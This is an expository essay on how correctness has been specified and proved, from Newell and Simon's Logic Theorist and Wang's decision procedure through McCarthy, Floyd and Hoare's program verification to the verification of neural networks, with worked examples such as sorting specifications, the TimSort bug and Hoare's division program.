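# Symbolic AI and the specification of correctness, from Newell and Simon to the verification of neural networks

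## Background: symbols, logic, specifications and neural networks

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) represents a problem as a structure of symbols and solves it by applying explicit rules. From the mid-1950s on, its researchers worked on logic, planning and games, borrowing much of their notation from mathematical logic. Computer scientists adopted the same notation as their main way of stating what it means for a program to be correct. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which nobody writes rule by rule, and some researchers now try to use this notation to state and prove properties of those networks. Understanding their work takes only a few ideas from logic and a little arithmetic.

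### Symbols and proofs

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs, set out the usual definitions of a symbol and a symbol system in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger pattern, called an expression or symbol structure. A symbol system contains a collection of these structures and processes that turn them into other structures.

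Arithmetic supplies a small example. Boyer and Moore (1983), in *Proof-Checking, Theorem-Proving, and Program Verification*, build the whole numbers out of 0 and s, where s(x) means the number after x. One is s(0) and two is s(s(0)). Two equations define addition:

0 + y = y

s(x) + y = s(x + y)

Each equation, read from left to right, is a rule for rewriting a structure. For example, s(0) + s(0) has the shape of the left side of the lower equation, with 0 in place of x and s(0) in place of y, so it becomes s(0 + s(0)). The upper equation then turns the inner part, 0 + s(0), into s(0), and the result is s(s(0)). A machine can do this by comparing shapes, without any information about what a number is. Newell and Simon similarly describe formal logic as a "symbol game" that people play with meaningless tokens under purely syntactic rules.

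That short calculation is very nearly a formal proof that one plus one is two. A formal proof, as Boyer and Moore define it, is a finite list of formulas in which every entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule of inference. An axiom is a formula that one accepts at the outset, like the two equations. A rule of inference allows one to add a new formula to the list once certain others are there. Examples are substituting equals for equals and modus ponens, which leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". A formal logic (Boyer and Moore say "logical theory") consists of a grammar for formulas, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference.

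Mathematicians use induction to prove that a statement holds for every natural number. They show that it holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number i, it also holds for the next number, s(i). These two finite arguments cover infinitely many cases, and most proofs about programs that repeat a step depend on induction.

Checking a formal proof is easy, and Boyer and Moore call writing a program to do it "a relatively modest exercise". Finding a proof is harder. A program can always determine whether a formula has a proof in a very restricted logic, such as one that only joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", but no program can do so for the ordinary theories of numbers and sets. A program could list every possible proof in turn and would eventually reach a proof of any provable formula, but it might run forever on an unprovable one. Practical provers therefore rely on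 heuristics, methods that may solve a problem but are not guaranteed to. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw used heuristics in the Logic Theorist in 1956.

Boyer and Moore's prover illustrates how much guessing a proof search can involve. When a user submitted the statement (x × y) × z = x × (y × z), the program chose induction on x, simplified the result, used the induction hypothesis once and then discarded it. It also replaced the product x × y with a fresh variable. This left the law that multiplication distributes over addition, which no one had suggested. The program proved that law by a further induction, and the whole run took about ten seconds. Replacing a goal with a more general one is risky because the general statement may be false, in which case the search will fail. But a bad guess can only waste time and cannot produce a false theorem, as long as every step obeys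 the rules.

The proof checker Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, relies on the same division of labour. According to its official textbook, automated search tools often trade guaranteed soundness for speed and can have bugs, whereas interactive systems like Lean require a justification for every step, down to the axioms. Most such systems also output the finished proof as an object that other programs can recheck. The person or machine that found the proof therefore need not be reliable.

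### What a specification is

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. It is the standard for judging whether the system is correct, so a program cannot be proved correct without one. Each condition in a specification is a correctness property. Sorting is the usual first example, and newcomers often specify it incorrectly.

Suppose a program takes a list of whole numbers and must return them in ascending order. The obvious specification is that no item in the output is larger than the item after it. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues point out in *IronSpec* that a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. A program that returns 1, 42, 100 when given 1, 6, 7, 2 could also meet it. Someone could write a valid formal proof that either program meets the specification.

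The missing condition is that the output must contain exactly the input's items, each as many times as it occurred there. A specification can also be too strict. If it requires the output to be identical to the input, only lists that are already sorted can satisfy it, and a correct sorting program fails on any other list.

Sorting can be specified in one line with two conditions. A textbook file hosted by Princeton University defines a function f as a sorting algorithm if, for every list, the output of f is sorted and is a permutation of that list. The definition doesn't restrict how f works, so both slow and fast methods can qualify.

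Boyer and Moore trace every bug to a failure either to prove that the program does what it should or to specify clearly what it should do. Mechanical proof checking can in principle eliminate the first kind. It doesn't help with a bad specification, because a specification records what somebody wanted, and there is no further formal document to check it against. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a specification correct, only test it. Their tests found ten specification bugs across six real-world verified systems.

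The sorting specification concerns only lists, but other requirements involve the world outside the program. Boyer and Moore used their prover to show that a simple program keeps a vehicle on course in a varying crosswind. Such a theorem is about wind and steering as well as code, and they called specifying the real world a major problem for this kind of work.

### Testing and proof

Most programmers check a sorting program by running it on some lists. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument that this can never be enough. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2 to the power 54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Hardware that performed a billion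 multiplications a second would need only about seven months, but the argument still holds, because the same hardware would never get through all pairs of the 64-bit integers that ordinary processors now handle.

Dijkstra concluded that testing is a way "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The problem gets worse as programs grow. If a program has N components and each has probability p of being correct, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p to the power N, so a program with a thousand components at 99.9 per cent each is more likely wrong than right. He proposed to stop treating the mechanism as a black box, and wrote that how far anyone can establish a program's correctness "depends critically upon its internal structure". In *Structured programming*, a shorter paper of August 1969, he therefore argued that a proof should depend only on the program's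 text.

An attempt to prove Java's standard sorting routine correct exposed a fault that an earlier repair had failed to fix. The routine, TimSort, cuts its input into stretches that are already in order, records their lengths, and merges them. The code reserves a fixed number of places for these lengths, which is enough only if each length is greater than the next one and also greater than the next two added together. A comment in the code stated this condition, and a merging step was meant to restore it whenever a new stretch was added.

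de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, set out to prove the routine correct and found that the merging step does not always do its job. Take the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. The step merges 25 and 20 into 45, looks at the last three lengths (80, 45 and 30), finds them in order and stops. But 120 is now less than 80 plus 45. By exploiting this they constructed an array of 67,108,864 items for which the record needed 41 places. The code had reserved 40, and the program crashed. By the estimate of de Gouw and de Boer, the number of computers, phones and cloud services that used TimSort was well into the billions.

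The researchers then repaired the routine and proved that the repaired version always finishes and never throws an exception. CWI, the Dutch research institute behind the work, described the proof as more than two million rules of inference. The researchers did not prove either half of the sorting specification, that the output is in order and that it contains the input's items. The word "verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows which property was proved. Proving both halves is possible for fast, practical code. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, report a complete verification of a Java version of one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms.

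### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation with a fixed layout. For Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, this is enough to settle its status: "neural networks are programs". Numbers enter at one end, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and puts the total through a simple function. A very common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive value and replaces a negative one by zero. For a unit with inputs x₁ to xₘ, weights a₁ to aₘ and constant b, the result is

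max(0, b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ).

The result is the unit's activation on that input, and it becomes an input to the next layer. Without the bend at zero or some other nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two tiny networks. Both take two numbers, x and y, and have three intermediate units and one output. In one, the intermediate units compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the output is ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). Since ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) always equals y, the output is y plus the amount, if any, by which x exceeds y, which is the larger of the two numbers. The reasoning is easy to follow and holds for every x and y.

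The other network has the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, −0.1, 1.13 and 0.97, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It outputs 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These outputs are close to the maximum of each pair, but for −5 and −3, where the maximum is −3, the network outputs 0.07. All three intermediate units are zero for that pair, which leaves only the constant in the last layer. A tester who tried only the first three pairs might well decide that the network approximates the maximum.

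Large networks resemble the unreadable one because nobody chooses their weights. A training algorithm starts from more or less random values, runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers for Kimi K3, the largest model with publicly released weights as of July 2026. Kimi K3's layers are more elaborate than the ones above, but they too consist of arithmetic on weights.

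A network's internals are its weights and the values of its intermediate units. Anyone who has the weights can read all of these numbers exactly. Newell and Simon said of machines and programs that "we can open them up and look inside", which is also true of a network. They also said that somebody had designed these artifacts, but nobody designed a network's weights. De Gouw and colleagues could catch the fault in TimSort because a programmer had written down what the merging step was meant to keep true. Weights have no such comments. Training sets each weight to a value that helps to lower the error over all the examples, and nobody assigns the weight a task. Researchers disagree about whether training nonetheless produces recognisable parts, which they call features and circuits.

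One can still write a specification for a network's inputs and outputs. Bollig specifies sorting for a network just as one would for a program, requiring that for all inputs, the outputs are in order and are a permutation of the inputs. Dijkstra's demand that the proof rest on the program's text is harder to meet, because the closest thing a network has to a text is its list of weights.

### Four views of correctness

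Computer scientists have never agreed on what kind of thing correctness is. For Newell and Simon, it was a test that a proposed solution passes or fails. John McCarthy, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare treated it as a theorem about the program. They proved it using preconditions, which must hold before the program starts, and invariants, which must hold at set points while it runs. McCarthy and others who worked on planning wanted a broader logical statement that covered an agent, its actions and its world. Their critics argued that proof cannot establish correctness in the sense that matters to users. All of them were arguing about systems that people had designed. For a trained network, the question is whether anyone can state a property of its internals that is worth proving, and then prove it.

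## Newell and Simon: correctness as a test applied to solutions

Newell and Simon designed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems of elementary logic, with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. They gave it theorems to prove from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, calls the Logic Theorist the first published example of automated theorem proving. Martin Davis had written a program in 1954 for proving theorems about addition, but did not publish the results.

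### A problem and its test

In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon defined a problem as a set of possible solutions and a test that recognises an actual solution. With a combination lock, the possible solutions are all the combinations, and the test is whether the lock opens. In theorem proving, the possible solutions are all finite sequences of formulas. A sequence passes the test if it is a formal proof, which here may also use known theorems, and its last formula is the one to be proved. The problem is hard because the set of sequences is so large, even though checking any one of them is easy.

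One way to search the set is to generate every proof in order of length. The search starts with the axioms, each of which is a one-line proof of itself. It applies every permitted rule to them in every possible way, then does the same to the results, and continues until the wanted formula appears. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who would supposedly type out all the books in the museum if given long enough. It is an algorithm in their sense because it guarantees a solution wherever one exists. But if ten moves were possible at every step, there would be ten thousand sequences of four moves and ten billion sequences of ten. They estimated that such a procedure would need on the order of thousands of years of computing time to prove theorem 2.45, from the opening pages of *Principia*.

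Newell and Simon searched with heuristics that did not guarantee finding a proof, but they kept the same test for whether a proof was correct. As with Boyer and Moore's later prover, a bad guess could waste time or miss a proof, but it could not produce an invalid one.

### How the Logic Theorist searched

Theorem 2.01 of *Principia* is the law that a statement which implies its own negation is false. In symbols close to the original, it is (p implies not-p) implies not-p. The Logic Theorist found this proof in about 10 seconds:

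1. (A or A) implies A. This is an axiom.
2. (not-A or not-A) implies not-A. Put not-A in place of A.
3. (A implies not-A) implies not-A. Rewrite the "or" as "implies".
4. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. Put p in place of A.

The rewriting in line 3 is allowed because *Principia* defines "A implies B" as an abbreviation of "not-A or B". Line 1 is an axiom, each later line follows from the one above it, and the last line is the theorem, so the sequence passes the test.

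The program found this proof by substitution. It searched its list of axioms and known theorems for one that it could turn into the goal by replacing variables and rewriting connectives, the words such as "or" and "implies" that join statements. If it found none, it could replace the goal with a different one, using detachment or chaining. Detachment is modus ponens run backwards. To prove B, the program looked for a known formula of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Chaining applied to goals of the form "A implies C". If "A implies B" was on the list, the program tried to prove "B implies C", and if "B implies C" was on the list, it tried to prove "A implies B".

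Proving Theorem 2.45, not-(p or q) implies not-p, requires detachment. An earlier theorem in *Principia* is (A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A). Substituting p for A and (p or q) for B makes its right-hand side the goal. Detachment then leaves the left-hand side, p implies (p or q), as the new goal, which is an instance of another earlier theorem, A implies (A or B). Written forwards, the proof takes five lines. The program took 12 minutes to find it because it could try many formulas on its list at each point, and most of them did not lead to a proof.

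Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems, and it proved 38 of them. Most of the 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory. The researchers knew that its methods could never prove one of the 14, and believed the same of another. The program reported failure after 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, which allows one to move the brackets in "p or (q or r)". That theorem is true, so a user cannot tell from a failed heuristic search whether a proof exists.

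### Wang's reply

The logician Hao Wang thought that this kind of search was unnecessary for these theorems. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for the IBM 704 that decides whether any given formula of propositional logic is a theorem. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) he compared its running times with those of the Logic Theorist.

| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
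| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | failure after 23 minutes | about 6 seconds |
| First 52 theorems | 38 proved | all proved in under 5 minutes |

Most of this time was spent reading cards and printing. Without that, the 52 theorems took less than half a minute. The program went through all 220 or so theorems in the first five chapters in 37 minutes, with less than 3 minutes spent on calculation. The Logic Theorist ran on a different machine, RAND's JOHNNIAC, so the speed ratios reflect hardware as well as method, but hardware does not explain why the Logic Theorist missed 14 theorems when the other program proved them all.

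Wang's method starts from the formula and breaks it into simpler parts. He writes an arrow with formulas on either side, and the line holds if some formula on the left is false or some formula on the right is true. For theorem 2.45, the starting line has not-(p or q) on the left and not-p on the right. A formula that begins with "not" can be moved across the arrow by dropping the "not". Moving both formulas this way leaves p on the left and "p or q" on the right. An "or" on the right can be split into its two parts, which gives p on the left and p, q on the right. Because p is now on both sides, this line must hold, and so must the original.

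Every rule removes a connective, and a formula has only finitely many, so the process always stops. If it stops at a line whose two sides share no letter, making every letter on the left true and every letter on the right false gives a counterexample to the original formula. The program therefore returns either a proof or a disproof, whereas the Logic Theorist could only return a proof or stop without an answer.

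Even with the guarantee, some cases take a long time, because some rules split one line into two. A formula with k connectives can lead to as many as 2^(k+1) − 1 lines. Wang gives an example with 13 occurrences of "if and only if", whose full proof has about 16,000 lines. He estimated that printing it would take five hours, though the machine could reach the answer in under 30 minutes if it did not print the steps. Another of his programs, for statements containing "all" and "some", proved 139 of the 158 theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia*, and he thought that small repairs would let it prove the rest. But he had no general procedure for deciding statements of that kind, because logicians had already shown that none exists.

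Newell, Shaw and Simon had rejected existing decision methods, such as truth tables, which try every combination of true and false. They argued that these methods do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang could not see why his proof of theorem 2.45 was any less acceptable. He also thought it unjust to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He expected readers to object that the two approaches were too different to compare, but he still wrote that, although one need not kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken".

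Newell, Shaw and Simon could have answered by pointing to their stated aims. According to the abstract of *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, they devised the program to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems, such as playing chess, discovering scientific laws and understanding English prose. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they wrote more specifically that a theory of problem solving should predict how well a solver performs on given tasks, and explain what processes people use and what mechanisms carry them out. By that standard, a student's wrong turns are data, and a procedure that never takes one would contribute little to such a theory. Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, adds that Wang's program took only the statements of the theorems and did not attempt proofs in the style of *Principia*,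 while the Logic Theorist built such proofs from the axioms.

This is a fair defence of the project, but not of the British Museum comparison, which made heuristics look indispensable in a field where a good algorithm was available. Wang's case depended on the field, since he accepted that partial methods would be needed where no efficient general algorithm exists, and gave number theory as an example. He wanted to put off studying such methods until they were needed, whereas Newell and Simon wanted to study them at once on material simple enough to follow.

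Neither side disputed what makes a proof correct. Wang even expected machines to help mathematicians by filling in and checking outlines of proofs before they helped by finding new theorems, and they did. The search for a proof is still separate from the test of its correctness when AI systems write proofs and Lean checks them.

### Tasks as states and operators

The Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. For its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell, Shaw and Simon recorded college students thinking aloud as they worked on logic exercises, and tried to write a program that behaved as the students did. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) describes a task by its objects and its operators, which turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. A typical problem is to find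 a sequence of operators that leads from a given object to a goal object, or to one with a required feature, such as checkmate.

GPS chose operators by means-ends analysis. It compared the present object with the goal, picked out the most important difference, and looked in a table for an operator that affects differences of that type. If the operator did not fit the present object, making it fit became a new goal. Newell and Simon's everyday example is a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. The car will not start and needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop.

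One of their logic exercises asks for a derivation of "(Q or P) and R" from "R and (not-P implies Q)". GPS first detected that R was at the wrong end, and an operator that swaps the two sides of an "and" gave "(not-P implies Q) and R". The left part now had "implies" where the goal had "or". The first operator listed for changing a connective applied only to formulas that already had an "or". To use it, GPS would first have had to change "implies" to "or", which was the original problem, so it rejected that subgoal as no easier than the one before. The next operator rewrites "A implies B" as "not-A or B". Two negations cancel, so the result was "(P or Q) and R", and swapping P and Q gave the goal. GPS set up 16 goals to find this three-step derivation. To show that the same heuristics work elsewhere, they also had it prove a trigonometric identity, (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, which took 33 goals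 and subgoals.

The final test only compares the current object with the goal. A match shows that the derivation is correct only if the operators are sound, and the people who set up the task supplied those operators, along with the list of differences. If someone had entered a rule of logic wrongly, GPS would have applied it like any other rule and reported success.

Newell and colleagues remark that programming fits the same description. The objects are possible contents of a computer's memory, and the operators are instructions that change them. A program is a sequence of instructions, and the programmer's problem is to find one "when certain features of the initial and terminal states are specified", which together form a specification in the modern sense.

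Simon (1963) tested this idea in *Experiments with a Heuristic Compiler*. An ordinary compiler translates an existing program into instructions for the machine. Simon's could start from a description of the relevant memory cells before and after the routine, and use the methods of GPS to find the instructions. If one cell holds x at the start and the description requires x in another cell at the end, the difference is the missing x, and a copying instruction removes it. RAND's summary of the companion report, *The Heuristic Compiler*, describes an investigation of the problem solving involved in programming and of the languages that better compilers would need. Simon wanted to find out whether writing a program is a problem in the GPS sense, not to offer a practical compiler. For short routines, it evidently was such a problem.

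Before-and-after descriptions suit a routine that runs straight through a few instructions, because one can follow the memory from the first state to the last. A program that sorts lists of any length must repeat some steps, and the number of repetitions depends on the list, so proving the program correct for every list requires induction. Simon's compiler used search and contained no inductive argument.

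### Programs as experiments

By their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon had restated the 1957 account of a problem in terms of symbols. Stating a problem means designating a test for a class of symbol structures and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a structure that passes the test. They offered this as an answer to the question in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can search for what they do not know, or recognise it when they find it. A person can have the test without the solution. Chess players, for example, know exactly what checkmate is, but no person or machine has a generator that produces only winning moves.

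The lecture's main claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means any symbol system of adequate size can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means anything that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. The symbols must also designate things. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object.

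Newell and Simon called the hypothesis "an empirical generalization and not a theorem" and compared it to the germ theory of disease. They supported it by citing two decades of programs for particular tasks and of symbolic models of human thinking, and the lack of any rival theory of comparable precision. The last point is weaker now, because neural networks do many of the things on the lecture's list, including language, vision and programming, and nobody supplied them with symbols for the things they deal with. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that analysis may yet find symbols inside them, perhaps among the disputed features and circuits.

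The lecture takes the same empirical approach to programs. Each new program is an experiment that "poses a question to nature", and its behaviour when it runs is evidence about the answer. Newell and Simon said that nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to show statistically that its search has become unmanageable, because a few runs and a look at the program will reveal the flaw. Dijkstra, writing a few years earlier, had also wanted to look inside the program, but to prove what it would do on every input, whereas Newell and Simon wanted to explain what it had done and build a better one.

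Newell and Simon did not set out to verify programs. The abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine*, their 1956 RAND report, uses "specification" to mean a description of the Logic Theorist in a formal language from which a programmer could write code, not a standard for judging whether the code was right. The 38 proofs are correct because each sequence of formulas passes the test, which anyone with a copy of *Principia* can apply again. Passing the test does not show how the program would behave on a 53rd theorem, which Newell and Simon would have found out by running it.

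A proof needs only one successful check, because its sequence of formulas never changes. A sorting program produces a new output for every list, and checking one output doesn't show that the others are correct. McCarthy, Floyd and Hoare wanted a theorem about the program that would cover every output.

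## McCarthy, Floyd and Hoare: correctness as a theorem about the program

John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp and led Stanford University's AI laboratory, regarded a program as a mathematical object whose properties follow from its text. On that view, testing a program on a few inputs is like checking a theorem by substituting a few numbers. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, McCarthy (1985) called it "a mathematical disgrace" that programmers still worked this way.

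McCarthy wanted the programmer to write a proof that the program meets its specification, and a computer to check the proof. If the check fails, the programmer repairs the proof, and perhaps the program too, and tries again. This may take as long as debugging, but a correct proof covers every input, so the job is finished once the proof passes the check.

### A mathematical science of computation

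McCarthy (1981) dated the proposal to 1960. He set it out in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a 1962 conference paper that he reissued in 1996. McCarthy wanted computer scientists to deduce facts about programs from basic assumptions, as physicists can deduce the orbits of the planets from Newton's laws. He accepted that any such theory leaves some true statements without a proof, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. But he expected those to be sweeping statements, such as the theory's own consistency, and not the ones needed to show that a compiler works. He also thought that computers would make formal proofs easier to write, because a computer will do far more work to check a step than a person will, so the steps can be larger.

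Like Newell and Simon, McCarthy defined a problem by the test that a solution must pass, but he wanted to prove that a procedure always produces one that passes. He wrote the procedure as a function that may refer to itself, for example:

g(n, s) = s if n = 0, and otherwise g(n − 1, n × s)

The function g is defined by g(0, s) = s and, for n above 0, g(n, s) = g(n − 1, n × s). To compute g(2, 1), a machine computes g(1, 2), then g(0, 2), and returns 2. McCarthy proved that g(n, s) equals n! × s for every whole number n from 0 up, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. The expression n! × s satisfies the same equations as g, because it equals s when n is 0 and (n − 1)! × (n × s) otherwise. Any two functions that satisfy these equations must agree wherever the computation ends, and it ends for every such n, so g(n, s) and n! × s are equal. McCarthy called this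 kind of argument recursion induction.

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) credited Alan Turing and John von Neumann with proving small programs correct before him, by the method that Robert Floyd later made general. Turing presented his proof, of a program that computed n! by repeated addition, at a Cambridge conference in 1949 (Apt and Olderog, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, 2019). He proposed that the programmer supply definite assertions that someone else can check one by one, and name a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. McCarthy added the general theory and the demand that a machine check the proof. He believed that the first program for checking mathematical proofs was the one his student Paul Abrahams described in a 1962 thesis.

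### Compiling and then running

A proof about a program's text is of limited use if the compiler translates the text wrongly. McCarthy therefore defined what it means for a compiler to be correct. His definition compares two routes from a program and its starting values to a final state of the machine's memory:

```
source program,     interpret      final values
starting values  ------------->    of the variables
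      |                                  |
      | compile                          | store
      v                                  v
machine code,          run         final contents
starting memory  ------------->    of memory
```

The compiler is correct if compiling a program and then running it always gives the same result as interpreting the source directly.

McCarthy and Painter (1967) proved a very small compiler correct in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*. Hutton and Bahr (2017), in *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*, call it the first paper on compiler verification. The source language has only constants, variables and sums. The machine has numbered registers and an accumulator, which holds the number it is working on. Its four instructions put a constant in the accumulator, load a register into it, store it in a register, and add a register to it.

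For a sum, the compiler first produces code for the left part and an instruction to store the result in a spare register, t. It then produces code for the right part, which may use only registers numbered above t for intermediate results, and an instruction to add the contents of t. The code for x + 3 therefore loads x, stores it in t, puts 3 in the accumulator and adds the contents of t. If x is 4, the accumulator ends up holding 7, the value of x + 3.

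McCarthy and Painter proved the theorem by induction on the expression. A constant or a variable compiles to a single instruction, whose result is plainly right. For a sum, they assumed that the code for each part works. The right part's code doesn't change the left part's value, which is stored in register t, so the last instruction adds the correct two numbers. Every expression is built from constants and variables by finitely many such sums, so the proof covers all expressions.

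Suppose the compiler had let the right part use register t as well. It would still handle (x + 3) + y correctly, but for x + (y + z) the code would overwrite the stored x with y and return y + y + z. A tester who tried only sums like (x + 3) + y would miss this error, but someone attempting the proof would find it, because the argument needs the right part to leave register t alone.

The machine had no jump instructions, so the compiler could not handle loops. McCarthy and Painter also assumed that "+" means the same operation in the source language and in the machine, which let them ignore sums too large for a register. Their ultimate goal was for computers to check such proofs. A programmer known as xiw has since added a formal version of their proof to Lean's mathematical library, in *formalize compiler correctness by McCarthy and Painter*.

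### Floyd's assertions

In most programming languages, commands change the values of variables, and a flowchart can show the order in which the commands run. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each arrow of the flowchart. The proposition must be true whenever the program passes along that arrow. For each command, one has to prove that if the proposition on the arrow into it is true, the proposition on the arrow out of it will be true after the command runs. Floyd called this requirement a verification condition.

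Once someone has proved the condition for every command, induction on the number of commands executed shows that if the opening proposition is true when the program starts, each later proposition is true whenever the program reaches it, including the one at the exit. The opening proposition is the precondition, and the one at the exit is the postcondition. A proposition inside a loop is an invariant, since it must be true each time the program reaches that point.

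These conditions do not prove that the program ever reaches the exit. To prove that it does, Floyd required a quantity that decreases at every step but cannot decrease forever, such as a whole number that never drops below 0. Turing had suggested this earlier, but Floyd attributed both of his methods to ideas of Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn.

Floyd also saw that a machine could do much of the verification. If the programmer writes a proposition at each entrance and at one point in each innermost loop, a program can fill in the remaining propositions and pass the verification conditions to a theorem prover.

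### Hoare's triples and the division program

Tony Hoare, then at Queen's University Belfast, applied Floyd's method to program text instead of flowcharts in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He introduced a notation, now written {P} S {Q} and called a Hoare triple, which means that if P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. He gave an axiom or a rule of inference for each kind of command, so a proof about a program is a formal proof like any other.

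His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

The sign ":=" gives a variable a new value. The postcondition is that x = q·y + r and that r is less than y. The proof rests on the invariant x = q·y + r with r ≥ 0, which holds each time the program reaches the test y ≤ r. With x = 17 and y = 5, the values are:

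| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

At that point 5 ≤ 2 is false and the loop ends, with 17 = 3·5 + 2.

The table is only a test. A proof for all non-negative integers x and y has to show that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it yields the postcondition when the loop ends. At the start, r = x and q = 0, so q·y + r = x.

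Hoare's axiom for assignment works backwards through the body of the loop. For the invariant x = q·y + r to be true after q := 1 + q, it must be true beforehand with 1 + q in place of q. Going back through r := r − y in the same way gives x = (1 + q)·y + (r − y). The right-hand side simplifies to q·y + r, which was equal to x before the pass began. The new remainder r − y is not negative, because the program enters the loop only if y ≤ r. When the loop ends, y ≤ r is false, so r is less than y, and the invariant supplies the rest of the postcondition. Hoare wrote this proof in 12 formal lines. He could leave out r ≥ 0 because he allowed no negative numbers.

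None of this rules out y = 0. In that case the subtraction changes nothing, the test 0 ≤ r is always true, and the loop never ends. Hoare's triple is still true, because it concerns only runs that finish. Adding the precondition y > 0 guarantees that the program finishes, because each pass then lowers r by at least 1 and r cannot drop below 0.

A program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 also satisfies the postcondition, since 0 = 0·1 + 0 and 0 is less than 1. A full specification must therefore require that x and y keep their starting values.

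Apt and Olderog call finding the invariant essential to the proof. Finding it is easy here because the programmer chose r to hold what is left of x and q to count the subtractions. For a trained network, anyone who wants an invariant about the intermediate values must first work out what those values stand for, if anything.

Hoare's case for proof was also practical. He wrote that testing often took more than half of the time spent on a programming project, and that some errors could lead to "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war". Assertions would also document what each part of a program is for, and proofs would show whether the program depends on a particular machine. For example, when a sum is too large, one computer may stop, another may return the largest number it can represent, and a third may start again from 0. Hoare's basic axioms for whole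 numbers hold on all three, so a proof that uses only those axioms is valid on all three. If people also proved the compiler and the hardware correct, he argued, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

Hoare conceded that proofs would be difficult even for very good programmers, and perhaps feasible only for simple designs. A Hoare triple is also of little use for a program that should never finish, such as an operating system, and researchers later turned to temporal logic for those.

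### Verifiers and solvers

James King, a student of Floyd's, built a program verifier that was the subject of his 1969 thesis. Boyer and Moore's *Program Verification* calls it the first mechanical program verification system. Such systems usually combine a generator, which turns the program and its assertions into verification conditions, with a theorem prover or proof checker, which is used to prove those conditions.

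At Stanford's AI laboratory, Igarashi, London and Luckham (1973), in *Automatic Program Verification I*, used Hoare's rules to build a generator of verification conditions for Pascal programs and showed how it handles the division program. The generator starts from the triple to be proved, finds a rule whose conclusion has that form, and makes the rule's premises its new goals, much as the Logic Theorist worked back from a theorem. For the division program, this leaves three formulas. The only one that takes any work to prove is that if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q). It contains no commands, so a prover with no rules about programs can handle it. The user still has to supply the invariant.

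Solvers came to check many of these formulas. A solver decides whether any values satisfy a set of constraints, so a verifier gives it the negation of the condition to be proved. Here the constraints would be x = r + y·q, y ≤ r and x ≠ (r − y) + y·(1 + q). The last simplifies to x ≠ r + y·q, which contradicts the first, so no values satisfy all three and the condition holds. Any values that did satisfy them would be a counterexample that the programmer could examine.

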